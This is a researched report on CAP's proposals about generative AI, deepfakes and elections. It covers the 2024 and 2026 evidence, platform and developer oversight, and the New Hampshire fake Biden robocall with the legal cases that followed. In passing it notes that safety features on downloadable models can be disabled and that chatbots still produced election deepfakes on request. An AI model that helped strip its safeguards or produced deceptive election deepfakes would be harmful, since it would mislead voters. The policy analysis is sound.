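# The Center for American Progress on generative AI, deepfakes and the 2024 elections

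## What CAP warned of before the 2024 elections, and what happened

The Center for American Progress (CAP) is a progressive policy institute in Washington, D.C. In 2023 and 2024, when tools that could fake a politician's voice or face had become cheap and easy to use, CAP published proposals for protecting elections from them. It directed these proposals to social media companies, AI developers, broadcasters and federal agencies. Other groups led much of the wider campaign on deepfakes, and CAP's contribution consists of a few documents.

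Two CAP teams did the work, Technology Policy and Democracy. Megan Shahi, director of Technology Policy, and Adam Conner, the vice president for that field, wrote most of it. Rebecca Mears, then director for Democracy, joined Conner for the last piece. In order of date, starting with two forerunners on social media:

- 2020: *Results Not Found*, by Erin Simpson and Adam Conner, on attempts to discredit a result after election day and the violence that might follow.
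- 2022: *Social Media and the 2022 Midterm Elections*, by Simpson, Conner and Ashleigh Maciolek, on online threats to that year's vote.
- September 2023: *Protecting Democracy Online in 2024 and Beyond*, by Shahi, on what platforms and AI companies should do before the 2024 elections.
- 1 February 2024: *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level for Everyone*, CAP's report on the companies that build AI models or put them into products, by Shahi, Conner, Nicole Alvarez and Sydney Bryant.
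- 4 September 2024: *CAP Comment on the FCC's Proposed Rule*, by Mears and Conner, in support of on-air notices for AI-generated content in political ads.

A search in December 2026 found no CAP work on AI and that year's midterm elections, though some may exist.

Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The term became common after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal campaign finance law, including the disclaimers required on political ads. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, cable and telephone services, so it has authority over stations that carry a candidate's commercials but not over websites that show them.

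### The warning of September 2023

Shahi wrote that more than 2 billion voters in 50 countries would have the chance to vote in 2024, including in the United States, India and the European Union. CAP warned that generative AI could worsen the existing threats of bots (automated accounts that pose as people), harassment and disinformation. It also said the technology made manipulated media "exponentially more difficult" to detect. Meanwhile, big social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X had scaled back the protections they put in place for the 2020 election. Layoffs across the industry had affected the trust and safety teams that deal with abuse, and in June 2023 YouTube had reversed its policy against false claims about the 2020 result.

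CAP's evidence for these claims was fairly thin. It cited a TechCrunch list of job cuts across the technology industry for the layoffs, and an April 2023 *Wired* article headlined "Brace Yourself for the 2024 Deepfake Election" for the trouble with detection. It offered no measurement to back the word "exponentially".

CAP did not predict that a deepfake would decide an election. Most of Shahi's recommendations covered routine platform operations during elections. Shahi gave AI companies a short section and promised more to come. The only deepfake Shahi described in any detail was a hypothetical video of a presidential candidate appearing to withdraw from the race. Shahi seemed most worried that AI companies, which looked unprepared, would cause harm nobody had thought of yet. In the press release, *Social Media Platforms and Generative AI Companies Must Take Critical Steps*, Shahi urged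 companies to "start now before it is too late".

A warning that AI *could* make old problems worse is hard to refute. It is still possible to ask how much worse they got.

### What researchers counted in 2024

Simon and Altay (2025) gathered the counts that academics, fact-checkers and companies made during the election year. Their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, is the fullest case that people overestimated the danger.

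| Where | What the researchers looked at | How much of it involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral messages, from 2 million WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 confirmed cases |
| European Union and France | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in both elections | 11 cases in total |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
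| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | Under 1%, by Meta's own count |

These percentages measure different things. Many people saw the viral messages, whereas a fact-checker's file contains whatever somebody thought worth checking. Meta was also reporting on itself. Every count relied on someone recognising AI content, which CAP said would get harder, so the true numbers are probably higher. No one knows how much higher, but even if the American figure tripled, more than four-fifths of the examples would contain no AI.

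Most of the rest relied on older methods. In the United States, the most common trick was to take a real picture or quotation out of context. Researchers in South Africa and Bangladesh also found "cheap fakes", crude edits and false captions that need no AI, far more often than deepfakes. Simon and Altay think this is because people share false stories that suit what they already believe, and a mislabelled photograph is good enough for that. They also cite an analysis of AI uses that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. Half were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to replicate without AI.

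Although such fakes were rare, a single one at the right moment might do the damage. The usual example is a fake recording that went viral in Slovakia two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. The recording seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud, and the pro-Russian candidate went on to win. Simon and Altay side with scholars who attribute both the clip's success and the election result to existing distrust of institutions, social division and sympathy for Russia. That is plausible, but the effect of the clip itself remains unclear.

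Their case rests largely on what political scientists know about persuasion in general. A piece of false content has to reach people, hold their attention and then change what they think or do, and most political messages fail at one of these steps. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. In a separate experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had real but very small effects on turnout.

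This argument has a gap, because those experiments tested ordinary campaign messages, which try to shape voters' opinions of a candidate they already know. A good deepfake gives voters false information, such as a fabricated confession, and people do change their views when they learn what they take to be new facts. Simon and Altay answer that people judge a recording by who vouches for it. AI can make the recording more realistic, but it can do little to make an unknown account look like the BBC. This seems right for national races that many reporters cover, but less certain for races that few do.

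Simon and Altay argue that if fakes had swayed large numbers of voters, polls and turnout would have shown something unusual. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects from AI but not subtle ones. They also grant that the warnings may have helped prevent trouble in 2024, in which case the lack of trouble is poor evidence against the people who raised the alarm.

### Why some still wanted new safeguards

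The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, was more worried in its review of the same year. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) agree that the worst cases did not happen and that AI did not transform the election, but they list many uses of it. Foreign governments filled copycat news sites with stories that appeared to be AI-written, campaigns imitated politicians in misleading ads, and activists used AI in efforts to suppress votes. The paper treats these uses as a pilot, since American companies were due to adopt AI widely only in the second half of the decade and its authors expected politics to follow the same curve. They therefore call for rules now, including mandatory disclosure of deepfakes in political communications.

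The two camps largely agree about 2024 but disagree about whether it is a guide to later years. Simon and Altay think the obstacles to persuasion will remain as the technology improves, and they fear that sweeping rules would chill legitimate speech. Panditharatne and colleagues think AI could have a larger effect on elections as the tools improve and more people have access to them.

CAP's actual wording was reasonably accurate by either account. For the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Jackson and Conroy (2024) interviewed nine practitioners and surveyed a wider group of experts. In *Apocalypse later?*, written three weeks before the US vote, they saw a consensus forming that AI's main short-term effect would be to make existing threats more common and easier to carry out. US intelligence agencies judged in September 2024 that generative AI was speeding up foreign influence operations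 but not revolutionising them. That is close to what Shahi had written a year earlier, though Shahi wrote with more urgency.

Counts of viral misinformation understate the harm from harassment. Jackson and Conroy report that synthetic sexual images targeted women running for office in Bangladesh's 2024 election, as had happened to Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's assembly, during the 2022 campaign. Such images can cause harm without changing any votes if they drive a candidate out of politics or keep others from running.

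### What the counts could not reach

Apart from the WhatsApp study in India, most of these numbers cover public posts and ads. They include little about private messages, and a phone call such as the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire leaves no post for a fact-checker to find. Local races are also poorly covered. Participants in the Atlantic Council research expected national media to debunk a fake presidential candidate quickly, but there may be no reporter to debunk a fake candidate for county office. Platforms have also been giving independent researchers less access to their data, so some of these gaps may be widening.

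Generative AI can also damage trust, a danger that Jackson and Conroy compare to a cancer rather than a heart attack. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had "A.I.'d" a photograph of a crowd at an airport rally. The crowd was real and numbered in the thousands. Studies of AI-generated content would miss this episode because it involved none. In a related problem, which researchers call the "liar's dividend", a politician can dismiss a genuine recording because everyone knows that recordings can be faked.

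A slow decline in trust is very hard to attribute to one cause. In a US survey from the 2024 campaign, four out of five people were worried about AI and election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. The news may have worried them, or people who were already worried may have followed more of it. If the news caused the worry, then warnings like CAP's do some harm themselves. Simon and Altay emphasize this harm, though they expect it to be small too.

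### The midterms of 2026

Political deepfakes became more prominent after the 2024 elections. In Virginia in 2025, a Republican candidate for lieutenant governor debated an AI-generated version of the Democrat who had declined to debate in person, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an ad in which a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, smiles at the camera and calls radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, as Reuters reported in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

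Spending on AI-generated political ads rose sharply in the 2026 cycle. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) noted in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. Later that month, the count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, was 220 ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The project called its figure "almost certainly" too low, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Deck (2026) noted in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total stood at $187 million after the vote and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

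The increase of more than 3,000 times started from almost nothing. The 2024 cycle cost over $15 billion, and $187 million would be a little more than 1 percent of that. The totals are also based on how an ad was made, not whether it fooled anybody. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, and many viewers probably took it for a cartoon.

In 2023, people mostly feared deepfakes from anonymous accounts and foreign governments, but in 2026 a national party committee put a deepfake of its opponent in its own ad.

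In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that the ads did not work. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won, and Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot. That fits Simon and Altay's view of persuasion, but it is weak evidence, since the party that bought most of the AI ads was having a bad year anyway and we can't know how the Texas race would have gone without them. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

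CAP's claim about detection has held up better than the fear that voters would be swayed. Brennan Center researchers tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and ran follow-up tests in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against conspiracy theories about elections. But Ahmed (2026) wrote in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most of them could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even material they had made themselves.

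## What CAP asked of social media platforms and AI developers

Software often fails to recognise a deepfake, so a platform may only learn of one when a person reports it. Much of what Shahi asked of platforms in September 2023 concerns what should happen after such a report. CAP's advice to platforms on deepfakes is scattered among about forty recommendations because it did not give them a separate chapter on AI.

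### A fake withdrawal from the race

CAP gives the example of a fake video of a presidential candidate withdrawing from the race. CAP says the platform should urgently check the video against its manipulated-media policy, which covers altered or synthetic recordings. If the video breaks that policy, the platform should delete every copy and block new uploads, but leave up posts that show the clip in order to rebut it.

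Shahi asked platforms to make sure their policies covered AI material in both ads and ordinary posts, since none of this works otherwise. Shahi also wanted a deadline for debunking such content once someone reports it, but never said how long it should be. This is a serious gap, because the fake recording in Slovakia went viral two days before the vote, and a three-day deadline would have been useless there. The same recommendation calls for "public figure carve-outs", which could mean either stricter or looser rules for fakes of politicians.

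Instead of removing a post, platforms could also label it, add context or introduce friction, such as a warning before a user shares it. CAP told them to consider how close the election was, but did not say which fakes deserved which treatment. A fake announcement on the eve of a vote that a candidate has withdrawn is an easy case, but an AI parody of the same candidate a year earlier is harder to judge.

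Shahi wanted platforms to be ready, in an emergency, to switch off whole features such as YouTube's video recommendations or Instagram's reels. They should set the criteria beforehand, practise the shutdown, and be able to defend the decision publicly and repeat it in similar cases. They should also document what they did, for later release.

CAP asked each platform for at least two reports on AI, one before the elections and one in late 2024 or early 2025. The reports would describe how the platform used AI to moderate content and protect elections, or what problems AI content had caused. CAP also asked companies to stop cutting their election teams, hire more people who could work in languages other than English, and set up one team to carry lessons from each 2024 election to the next.

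The last group of requests concerned outside researchers' access to data. Shahi asked each platform to give them real-time data and free use of its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software use the platform's. Shahi also asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and election observers used to track what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

CAP campaigned hardest to keep Meta's CrowdTangle tool running. In May 2024, CAP and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of 51 organisations and researchers. CAP and ISD (2024) asked Meta to keep the tool fully working until at least 31 January 2025, after the next president's inauguration. They argued that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, lacked some functions and that key partners could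 not access it. Meta kept to its closing date of 14 August. In the notice for an online event, *From Open to Opaque*, CAP complained that this was less than twelve weeks before the US vote.

### Who decides what is false?

Opponents of this kind of advice say it leads platforms to remove lawful political speech. Younes (2024) told a House committee that the censors decide what counts as misinformation, and that the word often describes information that conflicts with the agenda of those in power. The Supreme Court was then considering *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and several individuals accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to take down posts.

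CAP is a private organisation, so a company that follows its advice is not obeying the government. But Shahi also asked platforms to let election authorities into their "trusted flagger" programmes, which give selected outsiders a fast route for reporting posts. That puts officials in the position the critics worry about. Shahi acknowledged the attacks on these programmes but called the programmes essential, and said they needed clear guidelines and transparency. Shahi also wanted platforms to audit their automated filters for political bias and publish the results at least a month before each election. In *Free Speech or Free Rein*, a March 2024 article, CAP added that the case could hamstring both private and public efforts against disinformation.

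These answers are incomplete. A bias audit can show that a filter treats two parties differently, but it cannot determine who should rule on a disputed claim. This matters less for deepfakes than it may seem, because a platform can ask the candidate whether he or she has withdrawn. It matters more for Shahi's request that platforms also ban posts denying the legitimacy of past elections, because platforms would then be judging political arguments as well as recordings.

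The court ruled 6–3, without deciding the main question, that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because they had not shown that federal officials had probably caused the removals, according to FIRE's *Murthy v. Missouri*, a free-speech group's summary of the case. By then the lawsuit had already reduced the contact between federal officials and platforms that CAP wanted to increase. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the FBI stopped meeting social media companies about foreign influence campaigns in 2023, after a lower court's order, and that the federal cybersecurity agency had no contact with them on Election Day that year. The Missouri Attorney General's Office later announced a settlement in which the Trump administration accepted limits on federal pressure over online speech.

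### The gap behind the API

Shahi had four requests for AI companies in 2023:

- Write usage policies, including specific ones for elections that promote accurate information and prohibit misinformation.
- Say how they enforce those policies, and report each quarter on the action they take.
- Explain how enforcement differs between their own products and other companies' products built on their models, and whether they can see what happens in the latter.
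- Offer their content-moderation models free or at a reduced price, especially for checking material that their own AI has produced.

CAP's February 2024 report, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, centers on the difference between a company's own products and everyone else's. CAP calls a company that builds an AI model a developer, and one that puts a model into an app or service for users a deployer. Snap is a deployer because its Snapchat app has a chatbot, My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology through an API. OpenAI is a developer, and also a deployer when it runs ChatGPT.

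A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that training wherever it is used. In its own chatbot, the developer also adds filters that users cannot switch off. CAP found that developers mostly just gave safety advice to deployers, the companies that build products on their models. Deployers had to accept the developer's usage policy, but the terms seldom required them to install any safety tool. Microsoft was the main exception. Its service for businesses that use OpenAI's models included a compulsory content filter.

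CAP expected most use of generative AI to come through APIs, so it thought developers were concentrating their safeguards on the less-used route, their own products. It had little direct evidence of abuse through APIs. Its best example came from OpenAI's own GPT Store, where users share customised versions of ChatGPT. Hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots appeared within two days of the store's launch in January 2024, although OpenAI's policy prohibited them. If OpenAI could not enforce its policy in its own store, it was probably doing no better in products that others built with its API, but this is an inference.

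### An app that discourages voting

In one scenario, CAP imagines somebody building an app on a developer's model to keep people from voting. OpenAI had banned such apps in January 2024, including ones that misstate when or where to vote or tell people voting is pointless. CAP asked how anyone would report such an app.

A user who notices a violation can complain to the deployer, but the deployer built the app for that purpose and has no reason to pass the complaint on. To complain to the developer instead, the user has to know whose model the app uses, and developers did not require deployers to disclose that. Even a user who correctly guesses OpenAI may not find its feedback form, which CAP could not reach from OpenAI's help centre, usage policies or terms. When OpenAI announced its election rules, it said users could report violations, but only for customised GPTs.

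The developer can cut off the deployer's API access, which would disable the app until the deployer found another model. But the developer may never hear of the problem.

Filters would not reliably catch a message with the wrong polling date, because they look for harmful content, such as instructions for making a bomb, and the message looks much like an ordinary reminder. CAP said that developers' safeguards covered what a model produces, not what people use it for. An investigator would also need records of what the app had sent, and some developers kept them for only 30 days.

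CAP wanted every app to have a reporting function that reaches both the deployer and the developer. Moderation tools should be on by default, and deployers should have to justify turning them off. The developer would then keep access to that deployer's inputs and outputs for a period the industry agrees on. Developers would also need enough staff and the right tools to revoke access. Shahi and Conner (2024) went further in a comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical guidance on AI, saying that companies should not offer an API at all unless they can monitor and investigate how deployers use it and revoke their access when necessary.

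CAP asked AI developers to monitor outside apps extensively. A clinic or law firm that puts a chatbot on its website may not want the developer to read its clients' questions. CAP recognised that concerns about privacy and competition had made companies reluctant to police outside apps, and that Apple had faced competition complaints for requiring its approval for every app in its store. CAP told developers to find a balance but did not suggest what it should be.

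*Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, also called for a way to report apps. Its recommendations were much more specific about elections than CAP's. Harper recommended that developers ban deceptive, realistic AI depictions of political figures and not release tools for cloning real people's voices. CAP's February report has nothing as direct on deepfakes, although its proposals for reporting and revoking access would apply to the tools that make them.

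### Six developers, six months later

Later in 2024, Anastasia Dodd, an intern at CAP, and Shahi re-read the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. In *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards*, they concluded that none of the six had made the changes CAP recommended. They named four priorities: reporting by users, content safety tools, standard transparency reports, and clear documentation to help deployers follow the rules.

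CAP could not find a developer that required the whole set of safeguards, but "none" is a little harsh given the details that Dodd and Shahi provide. Microsoft reviewed each request to weaken its abuse monitoring and allowed it for only seven narrow kinds of use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered free tools for filtering the inputs and outputs of a deployer's app, which is close to what Shahi had requested in 2023. OpenAI had published a report on covert influence operations that used its products. Google Play, the Android app store, required generative AI apps to have a reporting function, but deployers did not have to forward complaints to the AI developer.

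A review like this can show what a company publicly demands of its deployers. If the terms contain no duty to pass on complaints, deployers probably have none, although a large customer's private contract might add one. But the review can't show what the company does in practice. OpenAI might have cut off dozens of abusive apps without announcing it, and another company might have had an excellent policy without enforcing it. Dodd and Shahi had good reason to say that outsiders had little insight into enforcement, but they went beyond their evidence when they dismissed the protections that developers require as "nothing more than lofty" goals.

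Researchers would learn more by testing the products, but leading AI companies' terms prohibited much independent safety research, and those who broke the terms could face bans or legal action, according to Stanford HAI's February 2025 policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

### Models that anyone can download

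These requests assume that the developer can cut off a user's access. Meta let people download its Llama 2 model and run it on their own machines, so it would have no API access to revoke from whoever built the voter-deterrence app on Llama. Meta's licence came with an acceptable use policy, but Meta cannot see how people use the model on their own computers, and CAP noted that bad actors can disable the safety features.

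CAP had no real answer on how to govern open models, and admitted that nobody else was sure either. It urged Meta, as the largest company releasing such models, to publish safety principles and build better guardrails and enforcement mechanisms for the industry. Seven months later, Shahi and Conner told NIST that there were still "critical unanswered questions" about how developers could enforce licences for such models.

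Stricter API rules would probably still stop careless or lazy abusers, who use whatever is easiest. A determined group would download a model instead, so the safeguards CAP wanted offer the least protection against such groups, including the foreign governments that worried many officials in 2024.

### The companies' own promises

Two weeks after CAP's February report, technology companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X signed an accord on deceptive AI at the Munich Security Conference. Their eight commitments for 2024 included assessing their models for election risks, trying to detect deceptive content on their platforms, addressing it appropriately, and telling the public about their policies.

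The accord overlaps with CAP's requests but commits companies to less. It sets no deadline for debunking and requires no quarterly figures. Just Security, an online journal on law and policy, pointed out that the companies promised "reasonable precautions" without defining "reasonable". The accord's definition of deceptive content covers only audio, video and images, so it would not cover an app that sends out false polling dates as text. None of the eight commitments addresses deployers, and Dodd and Shahi argued that developers could not keep their promises without strict rules for deployers.

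A year later, the Brennan Center checked how well the 27 signatories had kept their commitments, in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used three sets of answers: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates for the accord's website that September, and replies to its own questions in December. It rated each commitment as met, partly met, or no progress reported, based on the company's best answer.

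About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average they addressed about two-thirds of the commitments. Google described specific spending, including €25 million for a fact-checking fund. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what those teams did. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times.

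The Brennan Center acknowledged that it relied on the companies' own accounts of their work. A high rating therefore means that a company described its work well, and a company may have received a low rating only because it did not reply. Better evidence was not available because the accord had no agreed measures and gave outsiders no right to audit. The Brennan Center recommended that any future accord include independent audits funded by the signatories.

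### What companies did afterwards

Meta, the largest platform company, moved away from what CAP wanted on fact-checking. It announced in January 2025 that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Shahi had asked for a mixture of both. A note appears only once enough users who normally disagree have rated it helpful, so a platform that depends on notes can hardly promise to debunk a deepfake by a deadline.

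Research access also got worse in the one case CAP fought for, CrowdTangle, which did not come back. In Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, New York University researchers reported that they had collected just 71 examples of political uses of AI, and complained that platforms had increasingly cut researchers off from the data.

Developers have made a little progress on publishing enforcement figures. In 2025 Anthropic began publishing how many accounts it bans, but CAP had asked for a breakdown by type of abuse, with the actions taken against deployers as well as users. It is unclear whether any developer now requires its deployers to include a function for sending reports to the developer. Usage policies for elections are common but have not been enough to stop chatbots from making election deepfakes, which the Brennan Center's tests found them still doing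 days before the 2026 midterms.

CAP only partly kept its September 2023 promise to examine the AI concerns in greater depth in a future report ahead of the 2024 elections. The February 2024 report came out in time and went much deeper into AI, but it mentions elections mainly as an example. CAP's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists work up to October 2026 on subjects from military AI to personalised pricing, but no fuller report on AI and elections, and a search that December did not find one either.

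## The fake Biden robocall and the FCC ruling on AI voices

When CAP published its report on AI developers on 1 February 2024, a deepfake had already reached thousands of voters in New Hampshire. The policies CAP wanted from social media platforms would not have applied to it because it came by telephone.

On Sunday 21 January, two days before the state's presidential primary, people who seemed likely to vote Democratic received a phone call in a voice like Joe Biden's. The voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in the Republican primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite Biden word. It told listeners to "save your vote for the November election". Americans can vote in both elections, and the message did not explicitly deny that, but "save" implied that voting in the primary would stop a person from voting in November. Lawyers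 later argued over how much the word implied.

### A recording for $150

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, commissioned the call and wrote the script. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed the script at 8:57 on the Saturday morning to a street magician he knew who could use AI tools. The magician made two versions with software from ElevenLabs, the kind of voice-cloning tool that Harper wanted developers to withhold, and sent them back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

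Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting to make the calls. It used the equipment of its affiliate, Life Corporation, which passed the calls to Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put them onto the public network. Kramer told Voice Broadcasting to display the phone number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Sullivan was running a campaign for voters to write in Biden's name, which was not on the ballot. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a final sentence in a different voice, telling people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls. Sullivan knew nothing about this and had received eleven puzzling calls by about eight o'clock.

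It is unclear how many people heard the message or stayed home because of it. Kramer had asked for about 25,000 calls, and the FCC counted 9,581 by 7:12 that evening. The voters who later sued put the number that went through Lingo at 13,235, a figure the FCC had not verified, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). Kramer denied that the call had reduced turnout and noted that Biden won by a wide margin, as Fortune (2024) reported. That margin does not rule out the possibility that the call cost Biden some votes.

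Kramer said he wanted to show that AI needed regulating, and compared the call to a tester getting through airport security to expose its flaws. His behaviour at the time does not fit this explanation well. The morning after the calls, he texted the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and he later told him that nobody could trace the calls. The magician also said that Kramer had asked for their emails to be deleted. Kramer took responsibility five weeks after the calls, and only after the magician had gone to NBC News.

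### What the FCC ruled

On 8 February, 18 days after the robocall, the FCC announced in a press release headline that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls "illegal" (FCC 2024). The headline overstated the ruling, because calls with AI voices remained legal if they met the same conditions as other calls with artificial or recorded voices. The law firm Wiley explained this in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024).

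Those conditions come from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA). The Act forbids calls to homes and mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the person called has agreed beforehand, there is an emergency, or an exemption applies. Congress did not define "artificial". The FCC reasoned in its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. A federal appeals court had described the term similarly in 2023. The FCC added that a call in which AI plays a recorded message also uses a "prerecorded" voice.

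Kramer's message was a recording, so the TCPA would have covered it even if a human impressionist had read the script. The FCC's ruling matters more for software that holds a live conversation and generates its answers as it goes, because companies can no longer argue that such software is equivalent to a human agent and so falls outside the Act.

Under the FCC ruling, a caller who uses an AI voice needs the recipient's prior express consent, which must be in writing for a sales call. The ruling doesn't require the caller to mention AI when asking for consent. The message must state at the beginning who is responsible for the call.

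The FCC can fine callers who break these rules, and state attorneys general can sue them. Recipients can also sue for $500 per violation, which a court may triple if the caller acted knowingly. If all 9,581 calls had led to successful claims, damages would have totaled between $4.8 million and $14.4 million. However, few people sue over a single phone call, and three people sued in this case.

The FCC issued a declaratory ruling, which is a binding statement of what existing law already covers, and Goodwin (2024), another law firm, noted that it did not expand the Act's prohibitions. The FCC had been considering the question since before Kramer's robocall. It opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023 and said then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the TCPA. On 16 January, five days before the calls went out, twenty-six state attorneys general urged it to confirm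 this. No commenter objected. The robocall may have sped up the ruling, but Kramer's claim that the rules would never have changed without it is hard to believe.

The FCC credited the attorneys general and telecommunications companies and associations with asking for the ruling. It did not cite CAP, and it is unclear whether CAP itself commented on the call or the ruling.

The FCC had to propose new rules to impose new duties on callers, and did so in August 2024 in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). That proposal was separate from the one on broadcast political ads, which CAP supported.

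### Mobile phones and home lines

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has said the ban generally does not apply to non-commercial calls, which would include most calls about elections. That is broadly right for calls to home landlines but wrong for calls to mobile phones.

A campaign needs consent to call a voter's mobile phone with an AI-voiced message, even if it isn't selling anything. If it calls without consent, the voter can claim $500, or up to $1,500 if the campaign broke the law knowingly. The campaign can play the same message to a landline up to three times in any 30 days without consent, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*. The voter can claim the same amounts for a landline call only if the campaign broke some other condition, such as the requirement to provide an automated way to opt out.

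The FCC had used the TCPA against political calls before AI voices were an issue. JD Supra reported that it fined a company and its owners $5,134,500, or $4,500 a call, for 1,141 robocalls in 2020. Those calls warned that people who voted by mail would end up in a database used by police and debt collectors.

The three New Hampshire voters who sued had all received the Biden call on landlines, and Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation claimed the exemption for political calls. Judge Steven McAuliffe did not decide whether a fake like this could count as a political call, because the call had broken the opt-out rule either way. People who rang the number reached Sullivan's phone.

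A more careful caller could set up a working opt-out line, and the court would then have to answer the question that McAuliffe left open. But the caller would also have to say truthfully at the start who was responsible for the message. A deepfake that opens by naming the consultant behind it is unlikely to fool many people, so the identification rule may protect landline voters better than the consent rule.

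The FCC's ruling appears to be still in force in 2026, though the evidence is modest. CallHub, which sells calling software to campaigns, lists AI voices among the current rules in a guide it updated early that year. Courts now have more freedom to disagree with the FCC than they did in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, in June 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts may decide for themselves whether the FCC has read the TCPA correctly. A judge could now reject the FCC's view that AI voices are "artificial" under the law, but that seems unlikely because the word's ordinary meaning fits a cloned voice well.

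### Four cases, four outcomes

Only the voters' lawsuit relied on the TCPA.

| Case | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| FCC against Lingo Telecom | FCC rules on authenticating caller ID | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | State laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Not guilty on all charges, June 2025 |
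| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer | Voting Rights Act, TCPA and two state laws on campaign calls | $7,500 for each voter and a nationwide injunction, November 2025 |

The law firm Cooley (2024) pointed out that the FCC based neither of its proposed penalties on the AI voice. The agency pursued Kramer for displaying Sullivan's number. Displaying a false number is illegal if the caller means to defraud or cause harm, whatever the message says. This was probably the easier case to make, because every call displayed the false number. Under the TCPA, the FCC might have had to separate calls to mobiles from calls to landlines and deal with the political exemption.

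The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls and started with its usual fine of $1,000 per call. It then doubled the total because Kramer had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm. It said that the misuse of AI also justified a larger penalty, although the deepfake itself was not the offence. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented. Kramer never gave the FCC a substantive reply and has refused to pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

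American phone companies must grade each call by how sure they are that the caller may use the number displayed. Lingo's offence was giving the spoofed calls the highest grade without checking. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty and settled for $1 million. Under the settlement, Lingo must verify its customers' identities and may give the top grade only when it supplied the number itself (Mintz, 2024). CAP wanted AI developers to exercise similar control over the companies that build on their models. These checks could do more to prevent another such call than a fine that the culprit ignores.

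In the most serious case against Kramer, New Hampshire charged him with 13 felony counts of voter suppression, which carries a sentence of three and a half to seven years, and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. Prosecutors argued that the message suggested people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer admitted creating the robocalls, but a Belknap County jury acquitted him on all counts (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*).

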